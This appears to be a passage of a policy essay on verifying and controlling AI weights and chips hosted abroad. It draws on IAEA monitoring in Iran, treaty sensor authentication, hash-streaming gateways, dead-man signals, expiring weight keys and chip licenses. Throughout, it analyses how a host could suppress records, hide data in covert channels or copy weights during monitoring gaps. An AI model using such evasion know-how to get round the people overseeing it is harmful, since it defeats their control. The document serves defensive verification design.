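According to the same report, remote data collection and unattended equipment helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war limited inspectors' access. Inspectors use this term for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since they last verified it. The IAEA put the availability of its cameras, seals and other field equipment above 99.9%, which it attributed to spare components and preventive maintenance. That figure is based on failures per use, so it doesn't show how long the equipment produced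 no data.

### The sealed recordings in Iran

Iran shows what can happen when inspectors agree to collect their data later. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, along with its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal but agreed to leave the monitoring equipment running. The recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and the IAEA would get them if Iran returned to the deal. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months, according to the IAEA's June 2022 report to its board, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

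Nominally, this was only a delivery gap. The first recording gap came in June 2021, when an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged the IAEA's equipment. Iran let inspectors see the four cameras in September. One was in pieces and another was badly damaged. Bloomberg (2021), citing a confidential IAEA document, reported that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains. Iran didn't allow replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA couldn't rule out production at the workshop in the meantime.

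Iran then asked the IAEA to take the equipment out. Between June 9 and 11, 2022, inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant. They left everything in storage at those sites, again under seal, and the equipment recorded nothing from then on.

The sealed recordings quickly became less useful after that. In June 2022 the IAEA said that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. By September, after 12 weeks, it expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran handed over all its records and the recordings proved complete and accurate. In November it added that it couldn't rule out a significant change in the level of Iran's activities since June. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges and their main parts, heavy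 water and ore concentrate, and wouldn't be able to restore it.

The recordings could have shown how many centrifuge parts the monitored workshops made up to June 2022, except where footage from Karaj was lost. They couldn't show how many Iran made afterwards, so even a careful count of Iran's declared centrifuges would leave open whether others exist. Iran created this uncertainty by withholding the recordings and then stopping further recording, without having to forge footage or break a seal.

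A developer would take the same risk if it agreed to leave its logs in a sealed box in Abu Dhabi and collect them after a dispute. The seal would keep the host from changing the logs unnoticed, but the host would decide whether the developer ever got them. Streaming is safer because the developer already has all the logs up to when relations break down.

### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA kept regular access to Iran's enrichment plants after 2021, so it could still verify the enriched uranium they produced. That access ended on June 13, 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, a campaign the United States later joined. The IAEA halted its inspections and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA then lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear material as well. Its last estimate, for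 the day the attacks began, was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

The attacks may also have destroyed the old recordings. In 2022, inspectors left cameras and their data in storage at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Isfahan. The attacks hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan.

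Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged facilities over the following months, but not to the bombed ones. Inspections stopped again after the United States and Israel launched new attacks on February 28, 2026. By early June, inspectors had revisited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that the agency can't provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

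The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA doesn't know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran declared the plant the day before the first attacks, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next morning.

Satellite images are a poor substitute for access. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants, but couldn't confirm the purpose of the work there. Similarly, someone watching a data center from outside could tell from its power use and cooling that the chips were running, but not what they were computing.

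The two sides also disagree about why the gap continues. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four governments, cites the agency's view that no current technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors out. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The bombing started the gap, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the 17 months that followed. A developer could face the same argument if a missile cut the link to its data center and the host then kept the developer's staff out long after the repairs.

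### What a developer can rebuild after a gap

When contact returns, the developer should first find out whether there was a delivery gap or a recording gap. It sends the recorder a fresh nonce, collects the backlog and checks the chain. If the heartbeat numbers cover the whole outage, the recorder probably kept running. Staff then visit the site to inspect the recorder's case, compare the numbered seals on doors and racks with their own list, and read any local recorders with no outside link.

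Chips are fairly easy to recount. The exporter knows how many it shipped and has their serial numbers, and each chip can identify itself by signing a fresh nonce. Much of this can be done remotely, as the IAEA already does when it takes inventory of its own connected equipment. Staff only need to find the chips that don't respond, some of which will be broken.

If every chip responds, nobody has permanently removed any. But someone could have moved a chip during the gap and brought it back, or used it for forbidden work and then restored the approved software. A new attestation shows only the chip's current state, so the developer can start a reliable new record from that point but can't use it to verify what happened during the gap.

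Weights are harder to account for than chips because copying them leaves the original unchanged. A developer can confirm that every file it sent to Abu Dhabi is still there and intact, but someone may still have another copy elsewhere. The IAEA has a similar problem with centrifuges, since it doesn't know how many Iran made after the cameras came down. But a terabyte of weights fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum, whereas a centrifuge takes up space and needs parts, power and uranium.

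Sometimes the developer can at least rule out a theft over the network. If sealed equipment limited outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit per second and the gap lasted two hours, at most 900 GB could have left, which is less than the full terabyte of weights. Over a 30-day gap, the same limit would allow 324 TB, enough for hundreds of copies. The calculation assumes that nobody compressed the weights, tampered with the limiter or carried a drive out. Intact seals on the servers make it less likely that someone took a drive.

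Counting records can't show that nobody copied the weights. After a long recording gap, a careful developer would have to assume that someone did. It can replace its passwords and signing keys and keep newer models out of the data center, but it can't get a copied model back.

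## A stream that the host is allowed to inspect

A host could reasonably refuse to let the stream out at all. The recorder is a foreign device in a building full of other people's data, and the measures that keep the host from dropping an alarm also keep it from checking what leaves. The padded, re-encrypted buffer in the PillarBox example sends 0.8 Mbit/s, or 8.6 GB a day, whether or not anything has happened, and the host can't tell security records from anything else. At that rate, a recorder misused to steal customer data could send out a terabyte in under four months.

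Some of that data could be state secrets, since the Abu Dhabi cluster is supposed to serve Emirati government agencies. Even records that contain only security information can be sensitive. A door log shows when the guards change shifts, and a login record names an employee. Many countries restrict the export of personal data, so the host may need a legal basis for sending the log abroad or have to replace the names with numbers.

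Arms control negotiators met the same objection during the Cold War. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, the Soviet Union considered attempts to verify military activities without disarmament "tantamount to espionage". A host can also use confidentiality as a pretext for refusing the stream. The developer can test this by offering a stream that the host can read in full. If the host still refuses, confidentiality probably isn't the real reason.

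### Simmons and the test-ban sensors

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests. Each side would have sensors on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. Simmons used the word "host" for the country where a sensor stood. The sensor's owner had to be sure that the host hadn't forged the readings, and the host had to be sure that the sensor sent only readings.

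Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the solution as "authentication without secrecy". For example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A host without the encryption key can only guess, and the chance that a random guess passes is

`2^48 / 2^64 = 1 in 65,536`

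The host also needs a key to read the messages. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, the host can't have it in advance, because it could then forge readings. So the owner hands over each key just after its message has gone, which means the host can only check messages that have already left. With separate keys for encrypting and decrypting, the host can have the decryption key from the start. It can then read each message before passing it on, but still can't forge one.

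A modern digital signature does the same job more simply, because the record can be sent in plain text with its signature. Sandia still designs monitors like this. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a device that signs all its data at the source, numbers its messages, and destroys its private key if it detects tampering.

After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons reported a complete solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party contributes its own authentication channel and has to trust only that channel. Every party can read all the data, and nobody can forge a message undetectably unless all the parties collude. An outside arbiter can also check the data, which would help in a dispute between a developer and a state. This solution deals with forged, altered and replayed data, but it doesn't force a host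 to deliver a record that it has read and dislikes.

Simmons also found that a signature can carry a hidden message. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that the system needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge. If a message has more than one valid signature, the choice between them can convey information that the other side doesn't see, which in this case could have given away the missiles' locations. The National Security Agency thought the problem would be easy to prevent in practice, according to *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018). A host can reduce the risk by insisting on a signature method that allows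 only one valid signature per record.

### What each kind of inspection costs

If the recorder sends readable, signed records, they leave without delay, but the host can see the administrator's 2 a.m. login and drop that record. Heartbeats would still reveal the gap. However, the developer can no longer hide what was recorded, so a rogue technician can read the stream to check whether it includes something they did.

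Simmons's single-key method suggests a compromise. The recorder sends each record encrypted and gives the host the key ten minutes later. The host eventually reads everything, but too late to pick out the alarm. In return, it has to accept that a forbidden message would be gone before it could object. Two precautions are necessary:

- The recorder must give the host a hash of each key in advance. Otherwise it could later produce a different key that turns the message into something harmless.
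- The recorder must not release the forward-secure keys that authenticate its records. A host with one of those could compute all the later ones and forge records.

A more cautious host will want to hold each record for ten minutes and read it before releasing it. In the earlier example, a thief needed about 13 minutes to copy a terabyte of weights, so the developer would have about three minutes left to react. The host might also find a reason to object to releasing the one record that matters. The developer can limit the damage by having the recorder send a hash of each record immediately and the contents after inspection. If the host then refuses to release record 1043, the developer knows that the record exists and can ask for a reason.

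Fixed formats make inspection faster because a machine can do it. Each record contains only agreed fields in an agreed order, such as an event code, a door number and a time to the nearest second, with no free text. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* measures the room for hidden messages as the number of free bits per event times the number of events. Ten free bits in one record a second would allow 108 KB of hidden data a day.

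Cankaya suggests removing free bits or sending fewer messages, including fewer diagnostic heartbeats. But the developer relies on heartbeats to notice when the stream goes silent, so making them predictable is better than sending fewer. A host that reads every record can work out the latest sequence number and hash-chain value, so a heartbeat that contains only these carries no new information.

The collector's nonce is harder to make predictable, since it has to be random. It also travels into the building, and the host may fear it is a disguised command. The two sides can generate it together with a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a random number and publishes a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can choose the result, and the host can't know it before the collector reveals its half.

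The most restrictive kind of stream contains only hashes. The host keeps the records, and the collector can later demand any of them and check it against its hash. The collector learns promptly that a record exists but not what it contains. Short records need extra protection because they can be guessed. If a door sensor might send only two messages, for example, anyone can hash both and see which one matches. The recorder can prevent this by adding a random value to each record before hashing it. The random value stays in the building with the record.

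| Arrangement | Can the host check the contents? | When the developer learns of the 2 a.m. login | Can the host pick out the record before it leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and padded | No | Within seconds | No, unless it already knows of the login |
| Readable and signed | Yes | Within seconds | Yes |
| Encrypted, key released after 10 minutes | Yes, but only afterwards | Within seconds | No, unless it already knows of the login |
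| Held for 10 minutes | Yes | 2:10 | Yes |
| Fixed format, readable | Yes, automatically | Within seconds, in coded form | Yes |
| Hashes only | Yes, against its own copy | When it demands the record | Yes |
| No transmission | Yes | At the next inspection | Nothing leaves |

In every row except the last, heartbeats can still expose a dropped record within about a minute. Inspection therefore makes it easier for the host to choose which records to suppress, but does not let it suppress them unnoticed.

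### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hash-only system for treaties between rival states. It covers all traffic in and out of an AI data center, not just a security log. The host must later show that the work it declared accounts for the traffic. A developer with weights abroad could use the same system to keep evidence of someone slowly copying them, which a recorder that covers only doors and logins would miss.

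The Secure Gateway Device works as follows:

1. **Placement.** Outside traffic arrives encrypted and passes through a gateway that removes the encryption. The device sits between that gateway and the internal network. Every connection between the chips and the outside world has to go through it, so someone must watch the building for other routes.
2. **Cleaning.** Packet headers contain values that the sender can choose freely and could use to hide information. The device replaces them with random values from a coin flip between the two sides. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
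3. **Hashing.** A processor supplied by the collector's side hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets at a time. The host stores the contents.
4. **A separate fiber.** The hashes travel to the collector over an optical fiber that carries nothing else. Both sides note when each hash arrives, so the device doesn't need to send timestamps.
5. **A passive splitter.** This is a piece of glass that sends part of the light to the host. The host recomputes the hashes from its own data and checks that nothing else is leaving. The splitter has no electronics, and the host can't use it to interfere with what the collector receives.
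6. **Re-timing.** Hashes can be correct and still carry a hidden signal in their timing or in the light itself. They therefore pass through equipment that the host controls, which receives them and sends them out again on its own schedule. A splitter on the far side lets the hash processor compare what it sent with what came out.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. This is valuable because, as Cankaya and colleagues note, no single technique can reliably rule out flaws that a capable state might have hidden in a chip.

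#### Challenging the stored data

The collector's side later picks some of the hashes, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure computing cluster. The cluster hashes the data again and can rerun the work that supposedly produced it. The host doesn't have to show the data to anyone on the other side. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random challenges find at least one false record with probability

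`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Random challenges therefore work for detecting a secret training run, which would leave many false records, but work badly for a single login. If one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. A developer would want to demand every login record instead, which requires labels that show which hashes belong to logins.

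Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic estimate is that the host would have to store 1,260 PB a year for a data center with 100,000 chips. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

Storage raises a different problem in Abu Dhabi because the developer owns the secrets, whereas the treaty design assumes that the host does. A host that stored all traffic in readable form would have its customers' conversations and any weights the developer had sent over the link. The device can also hash encrypted traffic, so the developer could keep the keys while the host stores the encrypted data and checks the hashes against it.

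#### An untested design

Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal conceptual and say it still needs testing. Their Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a single link at the edge of a data center often carries 100 Gbit/s. The parts are more mature. Stock exchanges use similar equipment to copy and timestamp traffic at full speed, and other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that handle 100 Gbit/s, but those devices assume that one party can be trusted to run them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

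The design also leaves one large opening for leaks, because AI outputs vary slightly from run to run and someone who controls the outputs could hide information in the variation. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way, or a terabyte in under three days. To prevent this, the cluster would have to reproduce outputs exactly, or the device would have to remove the variation.

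### If the host cuts the fiber

Cankaya and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the host cuts the fiber that carries the hashes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the other side would notice the missing hashes but leaves open how to stop the host from dropping them.

The host could switch off its own re-timing equipment, which is on the only route out, and report a fault without ever touching the fiber. The hash processor would detect this through its splitter but couldn't report it until the link came back. If the processor kept a log, the log would help locate the failure afterwards. Missing hashes that left the re-timing stage point to the fiber or the collector, and those that never left it point to the host.

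Suppose the hashes stop at midnight and resume at noon. Later challenges still work for everything before midnight, because the collector already has those hashes. If the host can't produce matching data, it fails the challenge outright under the rules in Cankaya's working paper. But the design doesn't mention any storage for unsent hashes. If the hashes from those twelve hours are lost, the host can delete the traffic it wants to hide from that period and present the rest as complete, and the collector has nothing to compare it with.

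The device could store the hashes, but at the paper's maximum traffic, with 150 packets per hash, a 30-day outage would produce about 110 TB of them. It could instead keep a running Merkle root, which needs only about a kilobyte of working memory, while the host stored all the hashes and data. The device would hold the root in a sealed case and sign it when the link returned. The collector could then challenge any part of the missing period, and the host couldn't substitute other data. Cankaya suggests signed roots like this to protect against dropped hashes.

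With that addition, cutting the fiber would create only a delivery gap. To create a recording gap, the host would have to switch off the device or break into it. Switching it off would be expensive, because all of the data center's outside traffic passes through it. In his research note, Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, so a site with hundreds of such units would lose tens of millions of dollars a day. The host would not lose this revenue by switching off a recorder that only watches doors. The host could still try to route traffic around the device, so the design depends heavily on physical monitoring of a building that the host owns.

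Even if every hash were delivered, some stored data would be incomplete for innocent reasons. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. The working paper proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

### Monitoring devices that don't transmit

Some proposals do without a stream. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps and sensors that would record what AI chips exchange or how much power they draw. It suggests that in many cases these devices could have no internet connection. The host would then know that the devices can't easily send its secrets abroad, and that a foreign government can't easily send a message to many of them at once, perhaps to sabotage the data center.

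Trusted computers, either in the building or elsewhere, would analyze the recordings. If the computers were off-site, the verifying side would supply and guard them, and the host would control what information left them, which could be as little as a finding on whether the host complied. Inspectors would regularly examine a random sample of the sealed cases, with the host's representatives accompanying them, as in nuclear arms control.

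This makes sense for the rules Baker and colleagues have in mind, which concern the use of thousands of chips for several months. A finding that arrives three weeks late can still expose a forbidden training run, but it can't stop the theft of model weights.

Collecting data offline in batches also creates work. Cankaya points out that it requires a storage device that both sides trust, and both have to watch someone retrieve the data. Streaming hashes through a splitter avoids this. If the host's only worry is that secrets might leave, a stream of hashes that it can check is probably better than no stream.

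A sensor could also stay silent unless it detects a violation. In the working paper, Cankaya proposes this for sensors that would listen for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. This design reveals very little, but a host could cut the line without anyone noticing, since silence is normal. Adding a heartbeat would solve this and reveal hardly anything more.

### What later inspection gives up

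The biggest loss is fast detection of failures. If inspectors visit once a month, a recorder that fails at a random moment goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, compared with two or three minutes for a recorder that sends heartbeats. The host can use those two weeks to work on the recorder, its keys and its storage.

The developer also loses its own copy of the records, so the host decides whether the developer ever sees them, as Iran did with the IAEA's sealed recordings. With a stream of hashes, the host can still refuse to hand over a record, but it can't replace the record or deny that it existed.

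For most hosts, a mixed arrangement should be enough. The recorder sends door records, logins and attestation results immediately, in a fixed format that the host can read, with numbers in place of names. It sends only hashes of the detailed server logs, and the developer's staff examine the full logs on site. The host can check everything that leaves, and the developer still learns of the 2 a.m. login within seconds unless the host blocks the record. But anyone who can read the host's copy of the stream can see what the recorder has detected, so the host should give access to as few people as possible.

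## Dead-man signals that suspend use when contact is lost

When heartbeats stop, the developer soon knows that it has lost contact, but it may have no way to act. A command to shut the servers down has to cross the host's network, and the host can drop it just as it dropped the records.

The developer can regularly send permission to continue, rather than an order to stop, and equipment inside the data center suspends the service when the latest permission expires. A host that cuts the link to hide the 2 a.m. login also blocks the next permission, so suspension doesn't depend on the host relaying a message it would rather block.

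Heartbeats and permissions are both dead-man signals, meaning recurring messages whose absence triggers an action. The name comes from the handle a train driver must keep holding for the train to run. A missing heartbeat prompts people outside the data center to raise an alarm, close accounts or stop shipping chips. If a permission doesn't arrive, a machine inside the data center stops without anyone having to reach it. However, the host can attack that machine directly because it is in the host's building.

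### Expiring keys for model weights

The simplest permission is the key that decrypts the weights:

1. The developer ships the weights to Abu Dhabi in encrypted form and keeps the key at home.
2. When a server starts, it creates a temporary key pair in protected memory. It sends the developer an attestation that covers its software, the temporary public key and a fresh nonce.
3. If the attestation passes, the developer encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it with a lifetime, such as 24 hours. The host carries this message but can't read it.
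4. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts serving users.
5. Well before the lifetime ends, the server asks for a renewal with a new attestation. If none arrives in time, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

Many of the parts exist. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues note in *5G CATS* (2026) that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can attest to their firmware and to whether their confidential-computing mode, which protects data in use, is on. In November 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of a model, according to a *Wired* article excerpted by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

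The developer can also make renewal depend on complete records. If records 1043 and 1044 are missing, it can refuse the renewal, or grant a shorter one, until they arrive. The host can still suppress the login record, but the service will stop if the host keeps doing so.

Expiry makes a stolen copy of the encrypted file useless and prevents the host from running the original indefinitely after a falling-out. It has no effect on decrypted weights that someone has already copied, because the copy needs no further permission and runs on any suitable chips. It also doesn't stop a host that extracts the weights from memory without the recorder detecting it, since records and renewals then continue as usual.

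### The authenticated watchdog timer

In this scheme, software on the host's server counts down the key's lifetime. A host that takes over the software could ignore the deadline, though this would be harder with a separate timer.

Many computers contain a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless its software regularly signals that it is still working, but malware can send that signal too. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) describe an authenticated watchdog timer that accepts the signal only from a remote server. They built it for CIDER, a system that recovers hacked devices such as traffic sensors and elevator controllers.

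The timer starts when the device boots, and no software can stop it before the next reset. Xu and colleagues give one day as an example of the initial timeout. To postpone the reset, the device reads a nonce from the timer and sends it to the server with an attestation. If the server accepts the attestation, it signs a deferral ticket that contains the nonce and a number of seconds. The timer checks the ticket and adds the seconds to its countdown. When the countdown reaches zero, the timer resets the device, and protected start-up code then runs only software that the server has approved. The ticket contains a duration rather than a date, so the host gains nothing by setting the device's clock wrong.

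Xu and colleagues built the timer on a small separate board connected to the device's reset pin. The board's processor costs less than $3 when bought in bulk and needs about 200 lines of code plus a cryptography library. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* describes how a later system, Lazarus, put the timer in TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors.

CIDER's design does not cover physical attacks, and a host could cut the wire to the reset pin. The design also assumes that nobody can block the network forever, because network operators will notice and fix the problem, but in the Gulf the operator may be the one blocking it. A permanent block is a serious problem for CIDER, which needs the network to fetch clean software, but less so for a developer that only wants the server to stay off.

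### Licenses built into chips

Moving the check into the AI chip removes the exposed wire. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) proposes a security module on each chip that would stop it from operating without an up-to-date license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and suggests starting with firmware updates to exported chips.

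Petrie (2024) describes such an update in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each license is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip counts down the allowance, halts at zero and rejects any license it has used before. The owner of a chip with no internet connection could request licenses by email.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 GHz. A host could stretch the license to ten weeks by running the chip at a tenth of that speed, though it would get no extra computation. An allowance in cycles therefore limits computation well but is a poor limit on how long a chip can go without contact. The same is true of the budget of arithmetic operations that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes.

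Firmware has few defenses against someone who can open the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential function such as routing data. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, generates its own nonce, and works only after it receives a license for that nonce. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

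The public keys used to check the licenses are part of the circuit, so the chip contains no secret to steal. But sending out the nonces takes about 10 kB. If that figure is for one chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send 1 GB per renewal, which is easy once a day but would need 133 Mbit/s if done once a minute. A host that worries about hidden messages will also dislike a foreign device that emits random numbers.

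Almost three years after the CNAS report, no AI chip on sale seems to require a renewable license. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware version of such a license could reach customers within a year, because public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. The work since then consists mostly of designs. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a separate processor in a tamper-protected enclosure that would enforce rules on the chip beside it. Rajaraman and colleagues have designed a chip that would halt when it lost contact with a local 5G transmitter. They have simulated the timing of the radio link, but not the halting mechanism.

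A chip license and a weight key also protect different things. Stolen weights will run on chips that need no license, and a chip without the weights can still do other work. A developer mainly needs the key, while a government that controls chip exports mainly needs the license. Petrie suggests that future licenses could permit only specific model weights, which would combine the two.

### Choosing a lifetime

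Suppose each permission lasts for a time L and the server renews it every R. When contact is lost, the latest renewal is at most R old, so

`time until suspension = between L − R and L`

Any outage shorter than L − R does no harm. The longest unsupervised period is L, which also limits how much a thief with access to the decrypted weights could send out before the service stops:

| Lifetime | Renewed every | Outage it always survives | Most that could leave at 10 Gbit/s | Most that could leave at 1 Gbit/s |
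|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 750 GB | 75 GB |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes | 9 TB | 900 GB |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 108 TB | 10.8 TB |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 756 TB | 76 TB |

A 24-hour lifetime outlasts most outages, but at 10 Gbit/s it leaves time to copy a one-terabyte model a hundred times. A 10-minute lifetime leaves time to copy only three quarters of it. It would also have outlasted every interruption in the Swiss–Japanese heartbeat test, which all lasted under two minutes. But almost any fault that needs a technician would shut the service down, because it would last longer than 10 minutes.

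At Cankaya's estimate of $100,000 a day for 256 chips, shutting down a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $1.6 million an hour. A two-hour network fault would cost roughly $3 million with a 10-minute lifetime and nothing with a 24-hour one, at least for work that doesn't need the outside link.

A two-hour timeout is a reasonable compromise for the weights if sealed equipment limits outgoing traffic to 1 Gbit/s, since just under a terabyte can leave in that time. Chip licenses can last longer because a forbidden training run takes weeks or months, so a regulator loses little by leaving a chip unsupervised for a few days. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that the parties have time to restore contact by satellite or bring the licenses in on a drive.

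If the host saves up permissions, it can operate unsupervised for longer than the stated lifetime of a single permission. Deferral tickets in Xu and colleagues' design add to the time remaining, so ten one-day tickets issued in quick succession would allow ten days. CIDER also lets a device collect a ticket in advance for its next restart, which gives it another timeout period without contact. The developer therefore has to track how much time it has already granted. Petrie's 2024 proposal would require chips to prove that they have used their old licenses before they get new ones.

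A power cut can disable chips before their licenses run out. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip that restarts has no allowance left and has a new nonce, so its old license no longer works. If the power fails briefly while the network is down, the chips stay off until the link returns, however long their licenses were. A missile strike or a grid failure could easily interrupt both the power and the network.

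### Suspending in stages

The developer doesn't have to choose a single lifetime for everything. A thief needs administrator access or a large outgoing transfer, while ordinary users mostly need short answers from a model that is already running. Separate permissions can therefore run out at different times:

| Time since the last renewal | What the server does | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
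| 10 minutes | Locks out administrators and blocks large outgoing transfers | Maintenance stops |
| 2 hours | Accepts no new sessions but finishes those in progress | New users have to wait |
| 24 hours | Erases the key and the decrypted weights | The service stops until contact returns |

The early steps prevent most of what a thief could do during a day without contact, if the server's software and the traffic limiter are intact. A host that has broken into the server's memory still has the full 24 hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a similar middle step for chips, in which a chip keeps running at reduced capacity after its license expires.

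Xu and colleagues offer two other ways to soften a suspension. If a device's software is no longer trusted, the server can issue a shorter ticket, giving the device time to restart at a convenient moment. A developer could similarly renew permission for two hours instead of 24 after an unexplained gap, although it can't shorten a permission it has already sent. A device that can't reach the server can instead start in a "safe mode". An elevator, for example, could keep carrying passengers with its network connection switched off. A data center might likewise keep serving local hospitals with a smaller, less valuable model.

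The last step should still be reversible. Erasing a key from a server does no lasting damage if the developer has another copy, but some proposals go further. PowerCATS, a system that checks a chip's location through the power line, erases the key a chip needs to start up if the chip fails a check. Rajaraman and colleagues tried that rule on simulated data from their own location check, which times a chip's replies over 5G and by design rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. Over 1,000 checks each, it permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. That is about what one would expect, because the chance of at least one failure is

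`1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%`

Rajaraman and colleagues replace the permanent lock with a short lease that the chip receives each time it passes a check. When the lease lapses, the chip halts until it passes again. On the same data, no honest chip would have halted for more than one round. To catch a cheat that fails only some checks, the verifier flags any chip that fails 9 of its last 1,000. A timer in the chip's package ends the lease if the checks stop, so cutting the radio link also halts the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues don't recommend a lease length, leaving it to be set for each deployment.

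### Shutdowns by outsiders

A dead-man signal allows anyone who can break the link to stop the service. That could be a rival company, an extortionist or a hostile state that drags a ship's anchor across an undersea cable. Attackers can also overload the server that issues permissions, which would simultaneously suspend every data center that depends on it.

A longer lifetime helps because the attacker has to keep the link down that whole time. Xu and colleagues cite a Symantec finding that in the third quarter of 2015 fewer than 1% of network-layer denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, lasted more than 24 hours. That figure is old, and it doesn't cover severed cables or bombed buildings, which take much longer to repair. Extra routes help more. Renewing a weight key takes only a small message, so even a satellite link far too slow for the site's normal traffic can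 carry it.

If an attacker cuts every route for a day, customers abroad lose the service with or without a dead-man signal. The signal also cuts off users inside the country, whom the data center could otherwise have kept serving. In the UAE those users may include government agencies, which would give an enemy one more reason to attack the cables during a war.

The key that signs the licenses is an even better target. According to Petrie's 2025 paper, an attacker who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license.

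### Foreign control and the "kill switch" dispute

Hosts have good reason to dislike these mechanisms. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that relied on the model could lose it because of a dispute in Washington. The developer could cut off access by not renewing the key, without sending a command or giving a reason. US law may also take that decision away from the developer. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. If the law applied to models running abroad, the developer could use an expiring key to carry out such an order in Abu Dhabi without the host's cooperation.

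The objection is weaker for weights than for chips. The weights belong to the developer, and a customer using the same model from a data center in Virginia would depend on the developer just as much. The host has paid for the chips, though, and a license would let someone else switch off its property, even when the chips are doing work that has nothing to do with the developer.

Sharing control could make either arrangement more acceptable. If any two of three parties can renew a license, no single party can shut the site down by refusing or keep it running alone. To protect against stolen keys, Petrie suggested requiring a fraction of regulators, such as two thirds, to sign, and the same rule would reassure a host. Choosing the third party is the hard part, because one that always sided with the host would make the suspension useless to the developer.

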